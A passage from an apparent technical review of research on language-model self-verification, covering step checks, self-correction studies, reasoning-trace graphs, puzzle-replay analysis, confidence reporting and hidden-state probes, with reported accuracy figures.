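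They blame SelfCheck's first stage for its weaker result. SelfCheck hides the original step only partly, because the model has to read it to describe its target. If the step pursues the wrong aim, the description can carry that aim into the regeneration, and the new step then matches the old one even though both are wrong. Their own method has the model write down the concepts, approach and calculations it expects before it sees the step. When they merged that method's two stages and showed the step from the start, the share of faulty competition solutions that GPT-4 caught fell from 82% to 60%, so hiding the step clearly matters.

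### The self-correction dispute

Some researchers reported gains from having models review their own work, but others found that it often made the answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%.

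Earlier papers had reported improvements with the same kind of loop, but their experiments used the answer key to stop it as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

Llama 2's score on GSM8K after one round also depended on the wording of the request, ranging from 43.5% to 58.0%. None of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried brought the model back to its starting score.

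These results mix two abilities, noticing an error and fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and keeping track of swapped objects, and labelled the first mistake in each. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where those mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located the first mistake correctly 52.9% of the time.

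The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, had it write a different step there, and let it continue. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right answers wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers.

Having the checker reason more didn't reliably help. When GPT-4 had to reason before judging each step, its score rose from 65% to 91% on tracking swapped objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suspected that each additional check gave the model another chance to wrongly reject a correct step.

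*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems that require searching among possibilities and that a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the solver finds a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the familiar words disguised.

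GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it. If it rejected the solution, it tried again using its own criticism, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without feedback, and a program picked out any correct answer.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Program as checker | GPT-4's false acceptances | GPT-4's false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
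| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 0.5% | 97% |

When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it accepted 5 of 118 correct ones and 25 of 382 incorrect ones, so the colourings it accepted were less likely to be correct than those it rejected. Its verdicts were 72% accurate, while rejecting every colouring would have been 76% accurate. Models that check their own work more often err by accepting too much, but here GPT-4 rejected correct colourings by citing links between points that did not exist in the network.

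Self-checking raised the score by 15 points in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the smallest share of correct solutions, although the paper's title suggests that self-checking fails in general. The dispute was partly about which tasks people had tested. Self-checking helped when its error rates were low enough, given how many correct answers it could spoil, but in 2023 they were often too high.

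### Backward and forward checks in 2026

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several correction methods on 170 competition problems, with seven model settings from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google. These were mostly small or fast models rather than the strongest of 2026, and some had their longer reasoning switched off. The models' first attempts were right 45.6% of the time on average. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without outside help, raised that to 52.2%.

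The finding that self-revision loops generally make answers worse applied to the models of 2023. Self-Refine improved results in five of seven settings and left one unchanged. Some of that gain may come from extra time working on the problem, since a model with its longer reasoning switched off gets another chance to think when it revises.

The exception was the setting with the highest starting score, DeepSeek's V4 Flash with longer reasoning on, which fell from 88.8% to 83.5%. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones that could be changed to wrong. Tyen and colleagues had calculated the same effect for their swapped-object task. Even when given the locations of the mistakes, their procedure would have raised a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lowered another's from 99% to 92.8%.

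Zou and colleagues propose BiVerify, a method that combines a backward check with a forward one. The backward check tests the answer against the conditions in the question. The forward check lists the main claims of the solution in order and tests whether each follows from the question and the claims before it. If either check fails, the model revises the solution, or revises the plan for checking it if the check itself was inadequate. The method accepts a solution only after it has passed both checks, and a revised solution must repeat any check that the old version passed.

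| Method | Average accuracy | Wrong answers corrected (of 647) | Right answers spoiled (of 543) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward check only | 54.4% | 119 | 15 |
| Forward check only | 61.4% | 210 | 22 |
| Both | 65.7% | 261 | 22 |

Together, the two checks corrected 40% of the wrong answers and made 4% of the right ones wrong. Both checks can call programs to do algebra and test whether a set of conditions is consistent, so these results don't measure self-verification alone. But the tools don't explain the whole improvement, since an older method that also used Python averaged only 50.3%.

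Of the 1,190 first attempts, 421 passed both checks straight away, and about 81% of those were right. That works out to passing 63% of the right answers and 12% of the wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 5. The figure for GPT-3.5's verdicts on whole solutions in 2023 was 1.04, although the problems differ and GPT-3.5 had no tools. If only one answer in ten were right, a passed answer would have just a 36% chance of being right at the same error rates.

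### What a step check leaves out

In a step check, the model judges whether a line follows from other lines, which it takes as given, so the steps after the wrong circle should pass. Passing them is harmless if the check catches the original mistake, but sometimes there is no bad inference to catch.

Ling and colleagues describe a problem in which Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 pennies and then another 19. The question is how many pennies she has now, and the answer is 63. GPT-3.5 took "pennies" to mean an amount of money, converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267. The later steps followed from that reading, and the check missed the mistake.

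A similar problem can arise when a solver uses a result outside the branch whose assumption it depends on. In the equation with the false root, a checker that collects only the lines needed for the algebra behind x = −3 may well leave out the assumption that x is at least 2. If the solver later lists −3 as a root and cites the line x = −3, the conclusion matches the premise given to the checker. Trimming the context helped GPT-3.5 find ordinary mistakes, but here it removes the one line that would expose the error. Showing the full context restores that line but also brings back the distracting ones.

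A missing case is even harder to detect, because no step contains it. In the equation with the omitted interval, the model could regenerate every line correctly and find no contradictions. SelfCheck's formula counts failed steps, so it would give the incomplete solution the full weight of 1.

Writing the assumption into each line helps with the first problem. "If x ≥ 2, then x = −3" stays true wherever a checker reads it, and it does not support the claim that −3 is a root. To address the second, the solution must state that its cases cover every possibility, as Jaśkowski's rules require. BiVerify's forward check lists similar requirements among its claims, such as finding all solutions or giving a complete count. A checker can test such a claim like any other line, but only if the model listing the claims recognises that the problem requires it.

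## Checking reasoning that branches and backtracks

A step-by-step check treats a solution as a list of lines, so it doesn't track which branch each line belongs to. Researchers can now work out from the text how the lines depend on one another. This lets them judge each step in light of the steps it depends on and see how well the model's own checks worked during its reasoning.

### Turning a trace into a graph

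Lee and colleagues convert a trace into a graph of nodes joined by arrows called edges. Each node is a sentence or part of one, labeled as reasoning, planning, fact, restatement, assumption, example, reflection or conclusion. Each edge runs from an earlier node to a later one and has one of 14 labels. For example, an "infer" edge runs from a premise to what follows from it, and an "attack" edge from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

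In the earlier example, |x − 2| = 2x + 1, "Suppose x ≥ 2" is an assumption node, and infer edges run from it and from the equation to "x = −3". If the solver then remarks that −3 is less than 2, an attack edge runs from the assumption to that remark. "Suppose x < 2" is a second assumption node, which leads to x = 1/3 and then to the conclusion. No path leads from x = −3 to the conclusion, so the answer doesn't depend on it. If the solver had listed −3 as a root, there would be such a path, and a checker following it backwards would reach the assumption that −3 violates.

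The graph has no node for a case the solver never considered, so it doesn't show the omission directly. But the graph does mark the assumptions, and a checker can then examine whether they cover every possibility.

The graphs are sparse, with an average of 1.3 to 2.0 incoming edges per node, so a checker usually needs only a line or two besides the step itself, but the right lines are hard to find. When pairs of people labelled 31 traces by hand, they agreed closely. Google's Gemini models then labelled 1,260 more. Measured against the human labels, the best models scored 0.87 out of 1 for nodes but only 0.65 for edges, on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious labels. A single missing edge can make it look as though nothing depended on a step.

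### What became of the wrong steps

The models checked themselves far more often than is apparent from their final answers. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 checks per trace in the middle of the reasoning and 6.1 on a finished answer.

In some of the mid-reasoning checks, the model explicitly replaced an earlier statement. The replacements were correct more often than the original statements (84% against 64%) and were more likely to support a right final answer (20% against 5%). But most of the original statements were already correct, which suggests that many of these corrections were unnecessary.

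The graph is most useful for showing what happens to wrong steps. As noted earlier, an average of 79.6% had no connection to the final answer and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These averages cover three reasoning models on two sets of problems, AIME and GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions). The share that fed into a wrong answer ranged from 7% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both on AIME.

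Lee and colleagues looked at 30 of the unconnected errors by hand to see why nothing depended on them:

- In 12 cases the model had moved to a different approach.
- In 10 it had explicitly questioned and corrected the step.
- In 3 it had rejected the assumption behind the step.
- In 2 the step was irrelevant to the problem.
- In the other 3 the graph was missing an edge, so the error was in fact connected.

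Counting wrong steps is a poor way to judge a trace. DeepSeek-R1's 198 GPQA traces contained 2,928 steps marked as wrong, or about 15 per trace, and only 243 of those steps contributed to a wrong answer. A checker that ranked traces by their number of mistakes would partly measure how many approaches the model had tried.

Some wrong statements are intentional, such as the false assumption in a proof by contradiction and what follows from it. Process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, are badly suited to such traces. Lee and colleagues tested some of the best and found that 24% to 51% of the steps these models flagged as errors were plans or reflections, such as "let me try another way", which can't be logical errors.

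A better procedure starts at the conclusion, follows the edges backwards and checks only the steps it reaches, each against the assumptions of its branch. This isn't cheap, since using outside models to label the 1,260 traces cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 each. The correctness labels also aren't fully reliable. Lee and colleagues reviewed 153 steps that their judge, another Gemini model, had marked as wrong, and found that 61% were clearly wrong, 19% were somewhat wrong and 20% were fine.

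### Abandoned work can still do damage

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, give a reason to doubt that errors in abandoned branches are harmless. They took ten reasoning models, generated 16 traces for each mathematics or science question, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph with the failed attempts marked. They calculated the share of nodes that belonged to failed attempts.

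Among traces for the same question, those with a smaller share of failed steps were more likely to reach the right answer. This held for all ten models on both kinds of question. The share of failed steps also predicted correctness more consistently than the length of the trace or the amount of reviewing in it. Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions produce both more dead ends and more wrong answers.

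This kind of correlation could arise simply because a model tries more approaches when it is failing to solve a problem. So Feng and colleagues removed the failed branches from traces that had ended in wrong answers and let the models continue. Accuracy rose substantially. They conclude that earlier mistakes still influence a model's reasoning after it backtracks.

This fits with how the models work, because everything in the trace remains part of the input for the next token, whether or not the argument still uses it. A step can therefore influence what the model writes next without being a premise of it. Lee and colleagues find a similar mismatch. They compared their graphs with a method that hides one step from the model and measures how much the probabilities of a later step change. The method was not much better at predicting the graphs' edges than linking each step to the ones just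 before it.

Abandoned branches can be ignored when checking whether an answer is justified, but they should be considered when estimating how likely it is to be right. Simply counting the branches isn't enough for that estimate. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) analysed trees of wrong responses and found that both too little and too much branching were associated with errors.

### Replaying a trace against the rules of a puzzle

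Lee and colleagues had to rely on a language model to decide which steps were wrong. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) could use a program instead because they chose problems whose rules a program can apply. They had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, solve logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the Game of 24, and planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks. *ARBOR* analyses the resulting 11,718 traces in three stages.

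1. The parser, a larger language model, records what each step does. A step can derive a result, make an assumption, check a result, close a branch, commit to an answer, repeat something or do none of these. The parser also puts the content into a fixed form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. It doesn't judge whether the step is right.
2. The engine, an ordinary program, replays these operations in order and builds a tree. Each assumption opens a branch, and each node stores everything established on the way to it, such as the houses filled in so far.
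3. A set of tests compares each step with the state of the tree just before it.

The soundness test checks whether a new result follows from the state at its node and the rules of the problem. The viability test checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from a node. To check viability in a logic puzzle, the program compares the node with the puzzle's only solution. For the Game of 24, it tries the arithmetic on the remaining numbers, and for planning, it runs a planner from that node. A third test checks whether a final answer is correct and complete.

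Four of the failures that ARBOR looks for are mistakes of deduction or judgement:

- An infeasible derivation is a result that the model's established results don't permit.
- A false verdict is a check whose outcome contradicts the model's established results. It can pass something it should fail, or fail something it should pass.
- A false rejection closes a branch that could still reach a correct solution, for a reason that is untrue. This is narrower than false rejection in the sense used so far.
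- A premature finalisation commits to an answer that contradicts the established results or the task.

In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped Case 2, which could still have worked, and went back to Case 1. At step 90 it derived a result that contradicted Case 1's assumption, and at step 112 it correctly closed that case.

Li and colleagues ran a process reward model on the same trace. It accepted step 90, which contained the mistake, and flagged step 112, where the language model retracted that mistake. This was probably because step 90 seemed consistent with the steps around it, while step 112 contradicted what came before. To score both correctly, a checker has to know which case each step belongs to. Using the reward model's scores to train or filter a model would penalise it for correcting itself.

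Another of their puzzles shows how such a mistake goes uncorrected. The model was working out where Carol lived, given that Bob had to live next door. It tried Carol in house 4 and Bob in house 5, noted that a clue ruled out house 5 for Bob, and correctly rejected that case. Next it tried Carol in house 6. The only house next door was house 5, so it put Bob there, four steps after noting the clue that ruled it out. It should have rejected this case too, but it checked a different clue instead, which was satisfied, and left Bob in house 5 until the trace ended.

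"Bob is in house 5" does follow from "Carol is in house 6" and "Bob lives next door", so a checker that saw only those premises, as in the methods that trim the context, would pass the step. The contradicted clue was also nearby. Li and colleagues found that about three-quarters of infeasible derivations broke a constraint that the model itself had fixed within the previous ten steps, so forgetting something from much earlier is not the main cause of these errors.

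### How often the model caught its own mistakes

| | Logic puzzles | Game of 24 | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible derivations never checked | 59% | 44% | 40% |
| Checked and caught | 5% | 24% | 31% |
| Checked and passed | 36% | 32% | 29% |
| Repeated checks that changed the verdict | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Wrongly rejected branches the model re-entered | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |

In every task, Qwen3-8B caught fewer than a third of its infeasible derivations, mainly because it often didn't check them. When it did check one, it still accepted it 89% of the time in the logic puzzles, 57% in the Game of 24 and 49% in planning. These false acceptance rates are for single steps.

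The model could also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Given the numbers 4, 6, 8 and 10, it computed 6 ÷ (10 − 8) = 3 and then 8 × 3 = 24, using the 8 twice. When it checked this solution, it rejected it because the 4 was left over and didn't mention the repeated 8.

The third and fourth rows of the table need to be read differently, because passing an infeasible derivation is always a mistake, while leaving a verdict unchanged is right if the first verdict was right. Li and colleagues counted only repeated checks where nothing relevant had changed since the last one, and traces with such checks were more likely to end in a correct answer. Still, a repeated check that changes the verdict less than 5% of the time adds little information, much like GPT-3.5's repeated votes on each step.

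The model was much more likely to return to a branch it had abandoned without ruling it out (71% of the time in the Game of 24) than to one it had wrongly ruled out (18%). After a wrong rejection, the model used a median of 37.5% of the trace's tokens before it returned to the branch or the trace ended. But traces with a wrong rejection were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length, probably because there was usually another route to the solution.

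Sometimes the model re-entered a branch it had closed for good reason. In one puzzle, it ruled out house 1 for the person who liked cruises, then listed house 1 as a possibility again about 40 steps later. In the logic puzzles, 84% of these re-entries came without any statement that the model was reopening the branch, and 91% of the branches were dead ends. A checker that read only the later passage could not tell that the model had already ruled the branch out.

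The model's false verdicts were mostly wrong acceptances in the logic puzzles (92.5%) and mostly wrong rejections in planning (66%). Stechly and colleagues had already seen GPT-4 reject nearly all correct graph colourings, so the planning result is further evidence that self-checks don't always err towards acceptance.

A last check before answering often failed to catch errors. In the Game of 24, Qwen3-8B gave an invalid final answer 915 times, and in 67% of those cases the answer had already passed one of the model's own checks.

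Four language-model researchers reviewed samples of the steps that ARBOR had marked. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions, the group that contains the four failures above, compared with 9% of the steps that the process reward model had flagged as wrong. The comparison somewhat favors ARBOR, since it has access to the rules of each puzzle. The reviewers confirmed only 32% of the abandoned branches, so the counts of those are much less certain.

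### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In ReasoningFlow, checks made during reasoning appear effective, and most errors never affect the answer. In ARBOR, the model misses most of its mistakes. These findings seem to conflict but can be reconciled.

The studies largely agree that final answers depend on only a small share of the errors in a trace. In traces where Qwen3-8B committed to an answer, that answer depended on 6% of the infeasible derivations in logic puzzles, 14% in the Game of 24 and 9% in planning. In ReasoningFlow, the answer depended on about 20% of wrong steps. But most wrong answers in the Game of 24 and planning rested on at least one infeasible derivation. The share was 65% in the Game of 24, compared with 1% of right answers, and 79% in planning, compared with 13% of right answers.

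The studies also differ in which cases they count. The rise from 64% to 84% covers only statements that the model decided to correct. It leaves out every error that the model failed to notice, which can make the checks look better than they are. Li and colleagues started from the errors and looked at what happened to them. Of 100 infeasible derivations in planning, the model caught 31, checked but accepted 29, and never checked 40.

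The hand-checked sample from ReasoningFlow allows a rough like-for-like comparison with ARBOR. In 10 of the 30 unconnected errors, the model had explicitly corrected the step. If that third holds for all unconnected errors, which were 79.6% of the total, then the models explicitly corrected about 27% of their errors, within ARBOR's range of 5% to 31%. With a sample of only 30, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 40%, but the sample doesn't suggest that the models in ReasoningFlow were catching most of their mistakes. More often, an error was left unconnected because the model tried something else, which it may do without noticing the error.

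One difference is that Lee and colleagues studied larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, and one would expect these to check better than an 8-billion-parameter model. But failures did not consistently become rarer with size when Li and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Infeasible derivations became rarer from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but not from 8 to 32 billion, and the rate of false verdicts showed no clear change with either increase in size. These rates count failures per step, so they don't show whether the larger model caught a larger share of them.

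The tasks differ as well. In a logic puzzle, every new result has to fit with everything established so far, and one forgotten clue can ruin the grid. In a multiple-choice science question, a model can get a detail wrong and still choose the right option. The two methods also detect different errors. Lee and colleagues gave their judge each step with only the nodes within two edges of it, so it could easily miss a clash with a clue outside that range. They reported how many of the flagged steps were wrong, but not how many wrong steps the judge had missed.

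ARBOR gives better evidence of how often a model catches its mistakes, because its tests start from the mistakes and don't depend on another model's assessment of each step. But its numbers come from one small model on puzzles and planning. The method needs a finite set of possibilities that a program can search, and Li and colleagues leave mathematical proof to future work. Neither study can show how often the strongest models of late 2026 catch such errors in a long proof.

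### Finding where an error began

A checker may notice that something has gone wrong only well after the mistake. Suppose the problem is to find two consecutive whole numbers that add up to 15, which are 7 and 8, and the solver calls them 2k and 2k + 2. This notation is a mistake because it allows only even numbers two apart, but it looks harmless. The checker may not notice anything wrong until several lines later, when the solver gets 4k + 2 = 15, finds that k is not a whole number, and concludes that there is no solution.

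*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes a method for tracing such errors back to their origin. The method checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the method splits that stretch of reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists at most five steps where the error may have started, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewritten step fits with the steps around it. In a final call, the model uses this evidence to identify the origin.

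The new method's advantage over one that only checks forwards grew with the length of the chain. On an arithmetic task with adjustable depth, both methods scored about 99% at depth 2, but at depth 8 the new method scored 57% and the forward one 47%. On grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-32B, the new method found the first error in 68% of faulty solutions, but in only 45% when its last stage, the comparison of suspects, was removed.

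It also raised more false alarms on medical reasoning. With the same model, it located the first error in 40% of faulty solutions, compared with 18% for reading the whole solution. But it wrongly reported errors in 29% of correct solutions, compared with 1%. Its average success rate across faulty and correct solutions was slightly lower, at 56% compared with 58%. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many solutions are faulty and how much harm a missed error does.

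People can do this tracing when a tool shows them how the steps depend on each other. In a case study from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a participant used such a tool to examine a 97-step trace. She clicked on the answer, and the tool highlighted everything it depended on, so she could follow the chain back to the step where the error began. She also noticed that some marked errors didn't spread. The model had expressed doubt soon afterwards and gone back to change its earlier digits.

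Models can find the origin of their own errors to some extent, at least when they are told that an error exists. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had a model identify the first wrong step in a failed solution, return to just before it and try again. The new attempts succeeded nearly twice as often when the steps the model kept were in fact free of errors. The method uses no outside labels for the steps, but it uses an answer key to establish that the solution failed, which a model checking itself in practice would first have to notice on its own.

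An alternative is to catch each error before later steps depend on it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stops the model after every step, has a model translate the step into formal logic, and gives the translation to a logic solver. The solver adds the negation of the step's conclusion to the step's premises and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows from the premises. If the step scores too low, the model is given a short explanation of what went wrong and has to rewrite the step.

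This raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across eight sets of problems from 70.7% to 78.5%. But improving the steps didn't always make the answers more accurate. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions, the share of Gemini 2.5's steps that the solver could not verify fell from 76% to 28%, while accuracy slipped from 79.3% to 77.6%. The solver also checks only the translation, so a mistranslated step can pass. All later steps can use any conclusion that passes, so a result that holds in only one case has to be stated together with its assumption.

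## Whether a model notices its errors while it is reasoning

LogicTrack has a solver examine every step because nobody knows beforehand which one will be wrong. Checking would take less computation if the model could tell when it had made a mistake and stop there. It would have to notice that something is wrong, find where it went wrong, and repair it.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often a model notices its errors and how often it corrects them. Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but 68% of its wrong ones, so it noticed about a third of its errors. When it noticed an error, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about 28% to 40% of the changed answers were right.

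The location of an error matters in a long solution, unlike in a short trivia answer. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate their errors better when they write their reasoning as separate thoughts than as one continuous stream. Going back to the last correct thought then improved self-correction by 15% to 31%. In that test, however, a perfect outside checker, rather than the model, detected that there was an error.

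### Stated confidence at the point of error

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models notice a mistake as they make it. Four open-weight models made 15,200 attempts at school and competition problems. After every step, the model had to state its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was right. Theron kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so that the model would be able to correct a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the solutions with a reference and marked the first wrong step in 2,017 of them.

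If the models had noticed their mistakes, their confidence in the solution so far should have dropped at the steps where they made them. At those steps, it averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%, within about two points of its level in flawless solutions. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2% of the other three models' errors.

A standard measure of such a signal is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561.

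Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. For comparison, he did the same after correct steps. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Confidence at first error | After an error, 95% tag | After an error, 10% tag | After a sound step, 95% tag | After a sound step, 10% tag |
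|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low tag raised corrections by 3.7 to 22.5 points, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong and the solution up to that point was the same in both conditions. So the models could make some repairs that they weren't attempting, but they lacked a reason to doubt the step. Theron therefore identifies error detection as the bottleneck.

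The models also had serious trouble repairing errors. Even when Theron inserted a sentence saying that the step contained an error, they reached the right answer only 13% to 43% of the time. The low tag didn't make them better at telling good steps from bad either. In one version, the instructions told the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence fell below 50%. The tag then made Llama reconsider sound steps as often as faulty ones, and it used words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92% of its continuations in both cases.

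Theron offers three possible explanations for the flat confidence. Writing a step may make the model treat it as correct. The model may be unable to judge such steps at all. Or it may represent the error internally without changing the percentage it writes. Showing the model the same partial solution in a fresh prompt would help separate the first two explanations, but Theron didn't run that test.

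These models were also fairly small and had not been trained for long reasoning. Reasoning models learn from traces full of doubts and corrections, so the result may not apply to them, and is even less likely to apply to the largest models of late 2026.

### The same error under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested something close to the first explanation. He placed a wrong statement, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Because the wording was the same in both cases, a model that corrected the error only in the user's message had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply too.

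The table gives average accuracy for models without reasoning training. The last column gives their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Competition problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

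Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For the word problems in the table, this is 79%. The average over 14 models was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" cut that average by 89.3%.

He attributes the blind spot to training data. In several ordinary sets of training conversations, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of traces written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 of them. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models had little or none. The experiment can't show that authorship itself causes the blind spot, though, because putting the error in the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to respond.

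The headline figure comes mostly from errors that the models didn't make themselves. Tsui also took natural errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, as one would expect if most were shared errors. Pasting a model's draft into a new message is easy and worth trying, but on this evidence it won't correct most mistakes.

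Planted errors also make reasoning models look better at recovering from mistakes than they are. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into reasoning traces. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 43% of school problems and 82% of competition problems. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its traces) rarely corrected the slip in the trace, yet they gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of the school problems. But when a trace reached a wrong conclusion without a planted error, the final answer was right at most 11% of the time, by a calculation from the published percentages.

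Models can also recognise bad reasoning when asked, yet still follow it while writing. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, showed R1-distilled models passages of reasoning about an unrelated question. The models usually recognised these as irrelevant, but tended to continue them when the researchers inserted them into the models' own traces. The models had trouble recognising passages that tackled the right question incorrectly, even when asked. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after these incorrect passages helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved from scratch.

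### What the hidden states reveal

Theron's third explanation was that a model registers errors without reporting them. Researchers can look for this in its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether an answer is right.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split traces from six reasoning models where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the tentative answer in each piece as right or wrong, and a probe predicted that mark from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the piece. The probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic questions for an 8B model, and above 0.9 on AIME for a 32B model. Its probabilities were also fairly well calibrated, with an average error usually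 of 10 percentage points or less.

The models used this information poorly. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8B model at the first answer the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct, it wrote 24% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% when it was allowed to finish.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared how well a probe and the model's stated confidence distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. On 200 new problems, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, while the probe had 0.95. For four other models, the probe's AUROC on new problems was between 0.72 and 0.85.

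A probe can score well just by detecting which problems are hard, without telling a good attempt from a bad one, so these figures are weaker evidence for the third explanation than they seem. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for much of the probe's success. They generated 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to select one. For the 3B model, the selected solution was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For a 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice (70% against 72%).

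When they compared attempts at the same problem, the probe did generally rate the wrong ones as less likely to be correct. But the difference was tiny in one model and absent in the only reasoning model, though only 14 problems were usable for that test. The token savings don't settle whether the probe detects errors either, since a probe that recognised easy problems could also save tokens by stopping early on them.

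The probe didn't help the models correct their errors. Asking them to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points, while asking them to revise only the solutions that an answer key showed to be wrong raised it by one point.

A probe is also separate from the model. Someone with access to the model's internals has to train it on answers already marked right or wrong, and it may not work on other kinds of problems. For Zhang and colleagues' 8B model, a probe trained on school word problems scored 0.56 on the logic questions.

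### Checks that only confirm

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four reasoning models. Often about a third of the steps were reflections, in which the model commented on its own reasoning. Some reflections were "rethinks", which changed the strategy, and others were "rechecks", which went back over a result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of reflections, and 85% to 95% of those confirmed the earlier result. The models reflected more on the easier competition problems in MATH-500 than on the harder ones in AIME.

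*First Try Matters* (2025) found similar results for reflections that follow a model's first complete answer. Across eight models, over 90% of these reflections kept that answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

These percentages don't measure reliability, because a good checker should confirm correct results. But some of these confirmations are missed errors, as ARBOR found with Qwen3-8B.

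An example from Long and colleagues shows how a check can merely restate a claim. The model proposed that triangles ABD and ACB were similar because angle ADB equals angle ACB and the triangles share the angle at A. When it started to check this, it wrote again that angle ADB equals angle ACB, marked this "(as established)", and concluded that the triangles were similar.

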